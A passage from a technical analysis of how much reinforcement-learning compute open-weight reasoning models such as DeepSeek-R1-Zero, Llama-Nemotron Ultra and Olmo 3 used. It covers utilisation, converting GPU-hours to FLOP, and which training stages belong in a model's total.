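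Asynchronous training can also add arithmetic. After new weights arrive, Beam's generators finish the current turn with the old cache, then recompute the whole context at the start of the next turn. Partly because of this recomputation, the generators processed more uncached input tokens than they generated output tokens for much of the run, even though the cache covered over 94% of the input.

### Dividing the chips between generation and training

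Developers normally split chips between generation and training so that the generator chips together write about as many tokens per second as the trainer processes. Garg and Li estimate both speeds and the spread of answer lengths from short tests before a run, then simulate different splits.

Utilisation gives a rough version of the same calculation. A token takes 2N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on, so balanced pools have

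generator chips / trainer chips ≈ (trainer utilisation) / (3 × generator utilisation).

If the trainer runs at 30% utilization and the generators at 3%, the run needs about 3.3 generator chips for each trainer chip. Beam's RL used between 3.9 and 5.4 generator chips per trainer chip, with up to 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for training. At those ratios, each trainer chip would have done 12 to 16 times as much useful arithmetic as each generator chip if neither pool had waited and the trainer had used every token.

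Published splits of chips between generation and training vary widely, and the training chips often sit idle even when most of the chips are generating. The first four runs below are coding experiments by Chen and colleagues. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, describes the last run and counts nodes (servers that hold several chips).

| Run | Generation | Training | Time the trainer waited |
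|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, Prime RL software | 192 chips | 64 chips | 30% |
| GLM-5, Prime RL software | 128 chips | 128 chips | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, verl software | 24 chips | 32, later 48 chips | 30–60% |
| Qwen3-235B, slime software | 64 chips | 32 chips | 60% |
| *Olmo 3* | 20 nodes | 8 nodes | 75% |

The trainer can't always give up chips to restore the balance, because it needs enough memory for the model, its gradients and the training batch. The right split of chips also changes during a run as rollouts grow longer and the policy improves. For 55% of the problems in the GLM-5 experiment, every attempt by the policy succeeded. The software filtered out those groups of attempts, and the trainer could have used samples five times as fast as they arrived. Reflection resized Beam's trainer during the run, using five configurations in all.

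### Utilisation of a whole run

Published utilisation figures for RL usually cover only the trainer. The verl figure that *Planner-R1* used also ignores any time the trainer spent waiting. *ThunderSync* (2026) divides the trainer's FLOP by the full step time, so waiting lowers the figure, but the calculation still leaves out the generator chips and their arithmetic. The two methods can give very different results for the same run, and neither gives the utilisation needed to convert the run's total GPU-hours to FLOP.

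The first run in the table above allows a rough estimate of utilisation for the whole system. Chen and colleagues report 10.5% utilisation for the trainer, which had a quarter of the 256 chips. If this figure includes waiting, the updates used 2.6% of the operations all the chips could have performed. Generating the same tokens adds a third as much, for a total of 3.5%. If the 10.5% applies only while the trainer was working, the total is about 2.5%. Including the discarded rollouts raises the two totals to 4.8% and 3.4%, if those rollouts were as long as the others. All four estimates are below 5%, though this was an experiment with open-source software rather than a tuned production run.

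Pretraining utilisation also depends on which period is measured. Beam's was 21% at steady speed, but slow restarts after failures reduced the average to 18%. Only 77% of the total time went to steps that contributed to the final model, so useful arithmetic was about 14% (18% × 77%) of what the chips could have done over the whole period. Beam's report gives no utilisation for RL. It gives 7.7% for a later training stage with 512,000-token texts, but its FLOP count excludes attention, so part of the apparent drop comes from that omission.

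In its 2026 article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and 5–20% for RL. It chose a lower range for RL because so much of RL is inference. The article's appendix gives a different RL range for its simulation, with 1% as the 10th percentile and 10% as the 90th. The estimate from Chen and colleagues' run fits the appendix's range better than the main text's.

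### Choosing a unit and converting between them

FLOP counts are useful for comparing the work done in different training runs, because they don't depend on how efficiently the software used the chips. GPU-hours are better for estimating cost, electricity use and the number of chips a developer needs.

Better software can reduce GPU-hours without changing the FLOP count. According to the *Rollout Efficiency* survey, the asynchronous system AReaL raised throughput by a factor of 2.77, so the same rollouts and updates would need 64% fewer GPU-hours. The survey recommends comparing training methods by the accelerator-hours needed to reach a given quality. This measure reflects both faster execution and better use of each rollout, but gains of both kinds are reported for only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey.

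GPU-hour totals also depend on the type of chip and on whether spare chips are counted. An A100 does much less arithmetic in an hour than a newer chip, and some systems generate on older or borrowed hardware. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for Beam and kept the other eight as reserves that could run lower-priority jobs. Counting the whole rack would raise the total by an eighth.

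In the example run with 30 billion active parameters, generation is a quarter of the arithmetic but 77% of the GPU-hours. By the 8N rule, generation takes 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and updates take 7.4 × 10²¹. On chips with an H100's peak speed, generation at 3% utilisation takes about 23,000 GPU-hours, and updates at 30% take about 6,900. Utilisation for the whole run is therefore 9.2%. A conversion that used the simple average of 3% and 30%, which is 16.5%, would overstate utilisation because the chips spend most of their time at the lower rate.

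Suppose the developer publishes only the total of 30,000 GPU-hours. An analyst who applies 30%, a reasonable figure for pretraining, would get

30,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 ≈ 3.2 × 10²² FLOP,

more than three times the true figure of 9.8 × 10²¹. If trainers had also waited for rollouts, the GPU-hours would be higher and the error larger. At 5% utilisation for the whole run, the overstatement would be sixfold.

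With separate GPU-hours for the two pools, an analyst could apply a different utilisation to each and get a better estimate. With only the total, the analyst should report a range. Epoch AI's utilisation range of 5–20% gives 5.3 × 10²¹ to 2.1 × 10²² FLOP for these 30,000 GPU-hours, and the 1–10% range in its appendix gives 1.1 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²². Both contain the true figure, but the second spans a factor of ten.

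## How much RL compute did open-weight reasoning models use?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test of how well outsiders can estimate RL compute, because DeepSeek published its own figures after Epoch AI had made a detailed estimate. The paper released with the model in January 2025 did not state the batch size or the GPU-hours, so Epoch AI relied on assumptions in the estimate it published soon after. In September 2025, an expanded version of the paper in *Nature* gave both numbers, which imply that Epoch AI's estimate was about 45 times too high.

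### An estimate made without the batch size

Epoch AI multiplied four numbers to find how many tokens R1-Zero generated during training:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 rollouts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 × 10¹² tokens.

At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the estimated RL compute was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain the base model, DeepSeek-V3.

The step count and the average length came from graphs in the first version of the R1 paper. The other two numbers came from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematical reasoning. Epoch AI called the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty and noted that DeepSeek might have used 512 questions, which would halve the result.

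Epoch AI also compared the estimate with market prices. If RL ran as efficiently as pretraining, the GPU time would cost about $1 million. Buying 2 trillion tokens from DeepSeek's API would cost $2.2 million at V3's normal price, or $600,000 at the discounted price. Both calculations used the same token count, so their agreement doesn't show that the count was correct.

### What the GPU-hours ruled out

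The supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 hours costs $294,000. This figure made headlines, but it excludes the training of V3, which would cost about $5.6 million at the same price (The Decoder, *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*).

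DeepSeek writes the number of chips as "64*8", which means 512. Software that treats asterisks as formatting can drop the asterisk, which changes the number to 648. R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours, and 512 × 198 = 101,376 GPU-hours, which matches DeepSeek's total, whereas 648 chips would give about 128,000.

The GPU-hours put a ceiling on the run's arithmetic. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so at full 16-bit speed the chips could have performed

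101,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Epoch AI's estimate is 1.7 times this maximum. The chips can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, but even then they would have needed 85% utilisation for eight days, including the time spent decoding, to reach the estimate. Epoch AI calculates that V3's pretraining reached only about 23% utilisation.

### Counting again from the recipe

The *Nature* paper gives nearly everything needed for a direct count. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts per step, or 5.3 million rollouts in total. Epoch AI had assumed 524 million, based on fewer steps but 65,536 rollouts per step.

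The error may have come from how Epoch AI interpreted "batch size". Epoch AI took the batch size of 1,024 in DeepSeek's earlier work to be a number of questions and multiplied it by 64 rollouts per question. However, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports a batch size of 512 that counts rollouts. If the earlier figure also counted rollouts, the multiplication alone made the estimate 64 times too high.

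A reader could make a similar mistake with the *Nature* paper. Each round of generation produced 8,192 answers, enough for 16 steps, so the run's 10,400 steps required only 650 rounds. Multiplying 8,192 by 10,400 would overcount the rollouts 16-fold.

The paper's count of passes through the training questions is another check on the batch size. It reports 1.6 passes, which at 32 questions per step implies a set of about 208,000 questions. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the run would have used 8.2 million questions, or 39 passes through a set of that size.

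Average answer length is the main unknown, because DeepSeek published it only as a graph. Epoch AI read the graph's original version, which covered about 8,000 steps, as showing an average of about 4,000 tokens, with answers reaching about 8,000 by the end. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the length limit, and the paper reports a substantial jump in length. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, found that the finished R1-Zero wrote an average of 11,000 tokens per task. Its puzzles differ from DeepSeek's training problems, so this is only a rough guide to length late in training.

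With an average of 4,000 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 12,000 for the last 2,200, the average for the run is

(8,200 × 4,000 + 2,200 × 12,000) / 10,400 ≈ 5,700 tokens.

R1-Zero then generated about 30 billion tokens. The compute depends on which passes through the model are counted.

| Work included | FLOP per token | Total for R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and updates | 8N | 9.0 × 10²¹ |
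| Same, plus the reference model | 10N | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Same, plus attention during decoding | 12N | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Same, plus recomputed probabilities | 14N | 1.6 × 10²² |

R1-Zero's training used a reference model, and the attention term comes from Epoch AI. It is less certain that the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, so 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is a reasonable central estimate. An average rollout length of 4,000 tokens and the 8N rule would give 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, while 10,000 tokens and 14N would give 2.8 × 10²². Even if every rollout had reached the length limit, R1-Zero would have generated 211 billion tokens, a tenth of the number Epoch AI assumed.

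### Why R1-Zero's chips did so little arithmetic

Dividing 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by the 16-bit maximum of 3.6 × 10²³ gives a utilisation of just under 4%. The lowest and highest estimates above give about 2% and 8%.

The length limit probably explains much of this. The run took 198 hours for 650 rounds of generation, or 18 minutes per round. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek served R1 to users at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer would take 11 minutes to reach the initial limit of 32,768 tokens and 22 minutes to reach the later limit of 65,536. DeepSeek's software unloaded the generating models before loading those for the next stage, so one long answer could delay the whole round. If every round had at least one answer that reached the limit, generation would have taken 143 of the 198 hours. The true figure may be lower, because DeepSeek used speculative decoding partly to finish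 the longest answers sooner.

Epoch AI had calculated that RL would have to run at about 5% utilisation to take as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and it rejected figures that low as unrealistic. R1-Zero's utilisation was probably even lower, but the run took far fewer GPU-hours than pretraining because it needed much less arithmetic. Epoch AI overestimated the FLOP 45-fold and the chips' useful speed about ninefold. These errors partly cancelled out, so its estimate of $1 million for R1-Zero's GPU time was only five times DeepSeek's figure of $202,000. Its estimate for all the training that turned V3 into R1 was also about $1 million, 3.4 times DeepSeek's $294,000.

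If Epoch AI had known the token count, an estimate based on API prices would have been too low rather than too high. At V3's normal price, 30 billion tokens cost about $33,000, a sixth of what R1-Zero's GPU time cost. The GPU time cost more partly because it also covers the training updates, and partly because synchronous RL can't keep its batches full the way a commercial service can.

### R1-Zero's share of training, and what followed for R1

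R1-Zero's RL used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining (101,000 compared with 2.664 million), but only about 0.4% as many FLOP, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 0.8%. Both percentages are well below the original estimate of 20%.

Less is known about R1, the model that most people used. DeepSeek trained it in several stages, starting again from V3's base model and first fine-tuning it on a small set of readable solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the RL stage that followed ran "until convergence", which does not give a step count. The last RL stage had 1,700 steps. If each step used as much compute as one of R1-Zero's, about 9.7 GPU-hours, this stage would account for 16,500 of R1's 41,000 GPU-hours. The rest would cover about 2,500 steps of the earlier RL stage, or fewer if the total also includes fine-tuning.

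At R1-Zero's utilisation, 41,000 GPU-hours correspond to about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to help create the fine-tuning data for R1 but did not build R1 on R1-Zero's weights, so whether to add R1-Zero's compute depends on which stages count as part of R1.

The correction also makes fine-tuning compute larger relative to RL compute. Epoch AI estimated that R1's main fine-tuning set of 800,000 examples contained 6.4 billion tokens and called the compute needed to train on it negligible. By the 6ND rule, two passes over the set take 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than 0.5% of the old estimate for R1-Zero's RL but about a fifth of the new one.

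Before the *Nature* paper appeared, the old figure had become a reference point for other models. In a later article on how far reasoning training could grow, Epoch AI cited DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra as examples of models with more than 10²³ FLOP of reasoning training. DeepSeek's disclosure puts R1 below that threshold, and the estimate for Llama-Nemotron Ultra depends on an assumed utilisation that now looks too high.

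### Estimates from GPU-hours alone

Nvidia derived the 253-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that the main RL stage took about 140,000 H100-hours, or 10 days on 576 chips. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, which gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but warned that utilisation could be different for RL. It later adopted a range of 5–20% for RL, which gives 2.5 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

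The report mentions a setup that achieved over 90% GPU utilisation. This figure does not belong in the formula because it comes at the end of a discussion of memory and apparently describes how fully the software occupied the chips, not how much arithmetic they performed. Using it would give 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which by the 8N rule would require each chip to generate an average of 440 tokens per second and also train on them.

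Nvidia gives a peak generation speed of 32 tokens per second "per GPU per prompt", which could mean two things. We assume for both that the updates ran at 30% utilisation. If each chip produced 32 tokens per second, 140,000 GPU-hours would be enough for 14 billion tokens and 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. If each answer grew by 32 tokens per second, each chip produced 64, because each group of eight chips generated 16 answers at once. The run could then have reached 24 billion tokens and 4.9 × 10²² FLOP. Both calculations also assume that generation always ran at its peak speed, so Llama-Nemotron Ultra probably used less than 5 × 10²² FLOP, a third or less of Epoch AI's estimate. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, roughly 800 times as much as Ultra's 5 × 10²² FLOP.

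Its batch settings are also public. In each round, Nvidia generated 16 answers to each of 72 questions and split the 1,152 answers between two updates. The report calls this "2 gradient updates per rollout", using "rollout" to mean the whole round of generation, so each answer was used in only one update. A direct count like the one for R1-Zero would also require the number of rounds and the average answer length.

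The 140,000 hours probably exclude some supporting work. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether the policy's answers matched the reference answers. The policy's generators occupied all 576 chips, so the judge presumably ran on other hardware. Before RL, Nvidia had a smaller model answer every question eight times and removed the questions it got right at least six times.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full RL run for M1, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700 in GPU rental. That is 258,000 GPU-hours at an implied price of $2.07 per hour, so the reported time and cost are consistent. The run used more than 2.5 times the GPU time of R1-Zero. At 5–20% utilisation, it corresponds to 4.6 × 10²² to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

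M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters. Before RL, MiniMax trained the existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. RL therefore used about 2% to 9% as much compute as this additional pretraining, and a smaller percentage relative to all of the model's pretraining.

The number of tokens M1 generated is harder to work out. The paper mentions 16 rounds of updates for each batch of rollouts. If each round used different rollouts, as in R1-Zero, each generated token took 8N FLOP. If the trainer used every rollout 16 times, each token took 98N FLOP, and the same total compute would cover about a twelfth as many tokens. MiniMax also used dynamic sampling, so some rollouts never reached an update. Answer length matters less for M1 because it uses mostly linear attention. MiniMax calculates that M1 needs about a quarter of R1's FLOP to generate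 100,000 tokens.

### Estimates from tokens

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus shows how small an RL stage can be. It has 14 billion parameters and began as a model that Microsoft had already fine-tuned on reasoning. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes 90 steps of GRPO with a batch size of 64 and eight rollouts per question. Here the batch size counts questions, because 90 × 64 = 5,760, which matches the roughly 6,000 examples in the report. Epoch AI took an average of 10,000 tokens per answer from the middle of a graph, so the total is

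90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens.

Epoch AI then multiplied by 6N, which leaves out generation, and got 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 8N rule gives 5.2 × 10¹⁹. The training objective implies a reference model, and including it raises the figure to 6.5 × 10¹⁹. All three estimates are below 0.01% of pretraining compute. Microsoft released the model from step 90 because it had the best AIME score, but published graphs of the first 125 updates. Counting all 125 would raise each estimate by 39%.

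Olmo 3 Think 32B, a fully open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a second comparison of operations and GPU-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the model's trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, that is 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, plus any compute used for rollouts that the trainer discarded.

Post-training specific to this model took 96,561 H100-hours. It consisted of RL and a short stage of preference training, and generating RL rollouts used 87% of its energy. If nearly all the hours went to RL, utilisation was about 1.4%. Pretraining utilisation was about 30%, based on the 5.5 trillion tokens and the chip and day counts in *Olmo 3*.

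RL's share again depends on the unit. The next table compares Olmo 3 Think 32B's post-training with its earlier training. The GPU-hour and energy figures for earlier training cover everything from pretraining to the fine-tuning shared by the reasoning and non-reasoning versions, while the FLOP figure covers only the main pretraining run.

| Unit | Post-training | Earlier training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
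| GPU-hours | 96,561 | 1,120,912 | 8.6% |
| Data-centre energy | 98 MWh | 1,515 MWh | 6.5% |
| FLOP (RL only) | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |

The energy ratio is lower than the GPU-hour ratio partly because the trainer's chips often sat idle. Morrison and colleagues estimate that these chips drew 130 to 220 watts each, compared with about 600 for the chips generating rollouts. Energy is therefore a slightly better measure of work than GPU-hours, but it still gives decoding a high weight.

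Reasoning length made a large difference. In RL for the non-reasoning version of the same model, the trainer processed 564 million tokens, 1/33 as many as for the reasoning version. The post-training specific to the non-reasoning version took 7,128 GPU-hours in total.

It is not certain which version of Olmo these hours cover. The *Olmo 3* report describes about five days of RL for the first release, then another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. If the chips were reserved throughout, the extension alone would be 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the 96,561 that Morrison and colleagues report for all of the reasoning model's separate post-training. Their total may leave out part of the extension, or the run may have been interrupted. The FLOP estimate depends only on the token count, but the utilisation would change if the tokens and hours came from different versions.

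### Projects that started from an existing model

A developer that builds on another company's model does only some of the training itself, so RL can make up a very large or very small share of the compute it reports. *CantoneseLLM v2* and an Indian project, both from autumn 2026, illustrate the two extremes.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that RL with verifiable rewards took 1,697 GPU-hours for two models, or 2,472 including failed attempts. Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training took 327 hours combined. RL was 84% of the GPU time in the successful runs, but that share excludes the original pretraining of both models.

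The larger model, a mixture-of-experts design with 30 billion parameters, took 1,223 of the 1,697 GPU-hours, and a conventional model with 8 billion parameters took the other 474. The larger model activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it needs less than half as much arithmetic for the same text. Ranking the two models by active parameters alone would therefore put their GPU time in the wrong order. The larger model also trained for fewer steps, 300 compared with 400. Its answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the limit of 16,384, and generation took 87% of the time in a typical step.

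*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 H200 GPU-hours for 40 steps of RL. Supervised fine-tuning took about 17,205 hours and continued pretraining about 35,000, so RL was 1.4% of the recorded total. The project did much of its reasoning training through fine-tuning instead. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so 763 hours at 5–20% utilisation is 1.4 × 10²⁰ to 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The recorded total excludes discarded runs and experiments, as well as compute used to translate training text.

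Other reports give some details of the RL stage but not enough to calculate its total compute. *INTELLECT-3* describes RL on up to 512 H200s for a model with 12 billion active parameters, built on Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Each full day at that scale would use 12,288 GPU-hours, or 2.2 × 10²¹ to 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP at 5–20% utilisation. The run may not have used all 512 chips throughout, so multiplying this daily figure by the length of the project could greatly overstate the total.

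*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports reasoning results comparable to GPT-5's and attributes them to a larger computational budget. It also says that the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with fewer total FLOP. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek used more compute on reasoning than it had for R1, but they do not give an operation count.

Estimating RL compute for a model like *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also requires knowing the mix of effort levels in the run, as well as the length of a typical answer. Nvidia trained the model to reason at several levels of effort and optimised the medium level during RL. In tests, medium effort used about 40% as many tokens as the regular setting. If half of an RL run's rollouts were that much shorter, the average length would be 30% lower than an estimate based only on regular answers.

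### The runs compared

The table uses direct token counts where possible. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, MiniMax-M1, INTELLECT-3 and the Indic model, the FLOP figures assume 5–20% utilisation. A dash means the details above are not enough for an estimate.

| Model | Basis for the estimate | GPU-hours for RL | Estimated RL FLOP | RL compared with earlier training | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
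| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Steps, batch size and length limits | 101,000 (H800) | 6 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²² | 3.8% of pretraining GPU-hours; 0.2–0.8% of FLOP | Average answer length |
| DeepSeek-R1, without R1-Zero | GPU-hours and R1-Zero's utilisation | Up to 41,000 (H800) | About 5 × 10²¹ | Up to 1.5% of pretraining GPU-hours; about 0.2% of FLOP | Steps in the first RL stage |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | GPU-hours | 140,000 (H100) | 2.5 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³, probably below 5 × 10²² | Under 0.3% of pretraining FLOP | Steps and average length |
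| MiniMax-M1 | Chips and running time | 258,000 (H800) | 4.6 × 10²² to 1.8 × 10²³ | 2–9% of continued-pretraining FLOP | Utilisation |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Steps and batch size | — | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10¹⁹ | Under 0.01% of pretraining FLOP | Average answer length |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Tokens processed by the trainer | Up to 96,561 (H100) | About 5 × 10²¹ | Up to 8.6% of earlier GPU-hours; 0.5% of pretraining FLOP | Discarded rollouts |
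| INTELLECT-3 | Maximum number of chips | — | 2 × 10²¹ to 9 × 10²¹ per day at full scale | — | Days at full scale |
| CantoneseLLM v2, two models | GPU-hours | 1,697 | — | 5.2 times the project's other GPU-hours | Number of rollouts |
| Indic-first model | GPU-hours | 763 (H200) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ to 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.2% of continued-pretraining GPU-hours | Utilisation |

MiniMax-M1's range is probably too high. R1-Zero and Olmo 3, the two large runs with both a token count and GPU-hours, had utilisations of about 4% and 1.4%. At those rates, M1's 258,000 GPU-hours would amount to 1.3 × 10²² to 3.4 × 10²² FLOP. M1 would still have used more GPU time than any other run in the table, but it might not have done more arithmetic than Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

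The models with the smallest RL stages were also trained on data from other developers' reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron on data from DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia reports that fine-tuning could bring its largest model close to R1's performance but not beyond it, and that RL provided the remaining improvement. These rows count only the RL compute each developer added after fine-tuning on data from a model that had already gone through RL. They don't estimate how much RL would be needed to reach the same results without that data.

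## Which training stages and trial runs belong in the total?

Besides learning from other companies' models, many released models now learn from specialists that their own developer trained but didn't release.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes one such recipe in detail. Nvidia fine-tuned the base model on example solutions, then ran one RL stage over all domains together, with 8,192 rollouts per batch. It also trained more than ten specialists for areas such as software engineering, web search, office work and chat. In the next stage, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the model from the joint RL stage was the student and the specialists were its teachers. The student generated answers in every domain, and the teacher for that domain computed the probability it would have given each token. The update then moved the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's. Nvidia then trained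 new teachers from the improved student and ran a second round of distillation.

The specialist teachers started from different checkpoints. The software-engineering teacher started from the base model and had its own fine-tuning and two stages of RL. The office teacher started from the fine-tuned model, the instruction-following teacher from the joint RL checkpoint, and the competitive-coding teacher from the general-reasoning teacher.

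If the teacher is as large as the student, this kind of distillation takes 10N FLOP per generated token, the same as RL with a reference model, because the teacher makes one forward pass over each rollout.

*DeepSeek-V4* replaces the joint RL stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers, each with its own fine-tuning and GRPO. By that description, DeepSeek did the conventional RL on models it didn't release. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, also with separate fine-tuning and large-scale RL. Alignment training, once typically the last stage, can also take place in a separate teacher. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a teacher trained on human preferences handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation.

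### Three boundaries for one pipeline

An analyst could draw the boundary of such a pipeline in three places:

- **Direct path:** the runs that passed their weights along, from pretraining to the released model.
- **Contributing branches:** the direct path, plus side runs whose outputs trained the released model. These include specialists that scored its rollouts and earlier checkpoints that wrote its training data.
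- **Whole project:** all of the above, plus experiments, restarts and abandoned runs.

The table describes an invented pipeline for a model with 30 billion active parameters. Its joint RL stage is the example run from earlier sections. The figures are in units of 10²¹ FLOP and exclude the compute used by attention and graders.

| Part of the pipeline | Assumptions | All compute | RL only |
|---|---|---|---|
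| *Direct path* | | | |
| Pretraining | 15 trillion tokens | 2,700 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 50 billion tokens | 9.0 | 0 |
| Joint RL | 41 billion generated tokens | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Distillation | 10 billion generated tokens, at 10N each | 3.0 | 0 |
| Alignment RL | 5 billion generated tokens | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| *Contributing branches* | | | |
| Ten specialists | For each, 10 billion tokens of fine-tuning and an RL run as large as the joint one | 116.0 | 98.0 |
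| Earlier RL checkpoint | One RL run of the same size, then 200 billion tokens of solutions, a quarter of them good enough for fine-tuning | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| *Rest of the project* | | | |
| Pretraining experiments and restarts | 20% of the pretraining run | 540 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning trials | Three discarded runs | 27.0 | 0 |
| RL trials | Two half-length runs for each of the 12 large RL runs above | 117.6 | 117.6 |
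| Two abandoned specialists | Same size as the others | 23.2 | 19.6 |

Adding up the rows gives these totals:

| Boundary | All compute | RL only | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 2,723 | 11.0 | 0.4% |
| Contributing branches | 2,861 | 118.8 | 4.2% |
| Whole project | 3,569 | 256.0 | 7.2% |

The choice of boundary changes total compute by only 31%, because most of that compute is pretraining, but it changes RL compute 23-fold. The exact ratios depend on the invented numbers, but any pipeline with many RL-trained specialists will show a similar jump in RL compute when the contributing branches are counted along with the direct path.

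The direct-path figure also depends on how the developer combines domains. *MOPD* (2026) lists several alternatives to distillation, including mixed RL, which trains on all domains in the same batches, and cascade RL, which trains on them one after another. Both keep all the RL on the direct path. If the developer in the example had run the same amount of RL for the ten specialists in sequence on a single model, the direct path would include 109.0 × 10²¹ FLOP of RL instead of 11.0 × 10²¹.

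Developers can also average the weights of several models. Every model in the average contributes to the final weights, so its training belongs on the direct path. *Olmo 3* describes running the middle stage of base-model training twice, on 100 billion tokens each time, and merging the resulting models.

### Counting a shared ancestor once

A model's total should include the compute used to train its base model. If several models share a base, adding their totals counts that compute more than once.

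According to figures from Morrison and colleagues, Olmo 3's reasoning model took a total of 1,217,473 GPU-hours and its non-reasoning model took 1,128,040. Both totals are correct, but they include the same 1,120,912 hours of pretraining and fine-tuning. Adding them counts those hours twice and gives 2.35 million, 92% more than the 1.22 million the developers used.

Compute can also be counted more than once within a single pipeline. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia trained a model for 120 steps of RL, then used the resulting checkpoint both as the student and as the starting point for the teachers. Adding the full training totals of the student and the four teachers in the first distillation stage would count pretraining and those 120 steps five times. To avoid this, an analyst can list runs instead of models, record only the compute each run added, and count each run once.

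This rule doesn't specify how far upstream the list should go. Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Ultra's general reasoning teacher on about 33 billion tokens of science and mathematics solutions, generated mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so generating the solutions took roughly 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, excluding attention and rejected attempts. Pretraining V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3,000 times as much. If this pretraining were included, it would be a large part of the compute counted for Nvidia's model and for every other model trained on V4-Pro's output.

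### Arguments for narrow and wide boundaries

Epoch AI adds pretraining and post-training compute, counting one FLOP of RL the same as one FLOP of pretraining, and leaves out ancillary uses such as generating synthetic data. This definition doesn't specify whether a specialist's RL is part of the released model's post-training. Epoch AI's joint article with Google DeepMind's policy writers treats distillation as separate from pretraining and post-training, which suggests leaving the specialists out. In the example, that gives the direct-path total of 2,723 × 10²¹ FLOP. Including the ten specialists would give 2,839 × 10²¹ FLOP.

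The joint article argues for a simple count on practical grounds. Before training starts, developers decide roughly how much compute to use. Others can audit the amount afterwards, and the results are comparable across organisations. A whole-project total is much harder to check. It also requires deciding how to divide the compute used in experiments among models, since one experiment may improve several later releases.

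The same article gives reasons for a wider count. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% as much training compute. Leaving out the teacher would greatly understate the compute needed to produce DistilBERT. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. Morrison and colleagues report about 4.9 million GPU-hours of data generation for Olmo 3, four times the hours spent training the 32-billion-parameter models. The data generation ran on AMD's MI250X, an older and slower chip than the H100s used for training, and the data served several models, so the ratio overstates the difference in compute per model.

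Results from Nemotron 3 Ultra support including specialist teachers in the total. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the student scored 31.0 before distillation and 44.4 after it, compared with 51.0 for the search teacher. Most of that improvement depended on this teacher, which the direct path leaves out. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, distillation closed only 17% of the gap between the student and a second teacher. The contributing-branches boundary counts both teachers in full, even though much less of the second teacher's advantage reached the released model.

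This middle boundary is probably the most useful for measuring RL, because a developer can't change the total by moving RL from the main model into specialists. Outsiders will often have to count only the direct path, since reports rarely include the specialists' step counts or GPU-hours.

### Final runs as a share of development spending

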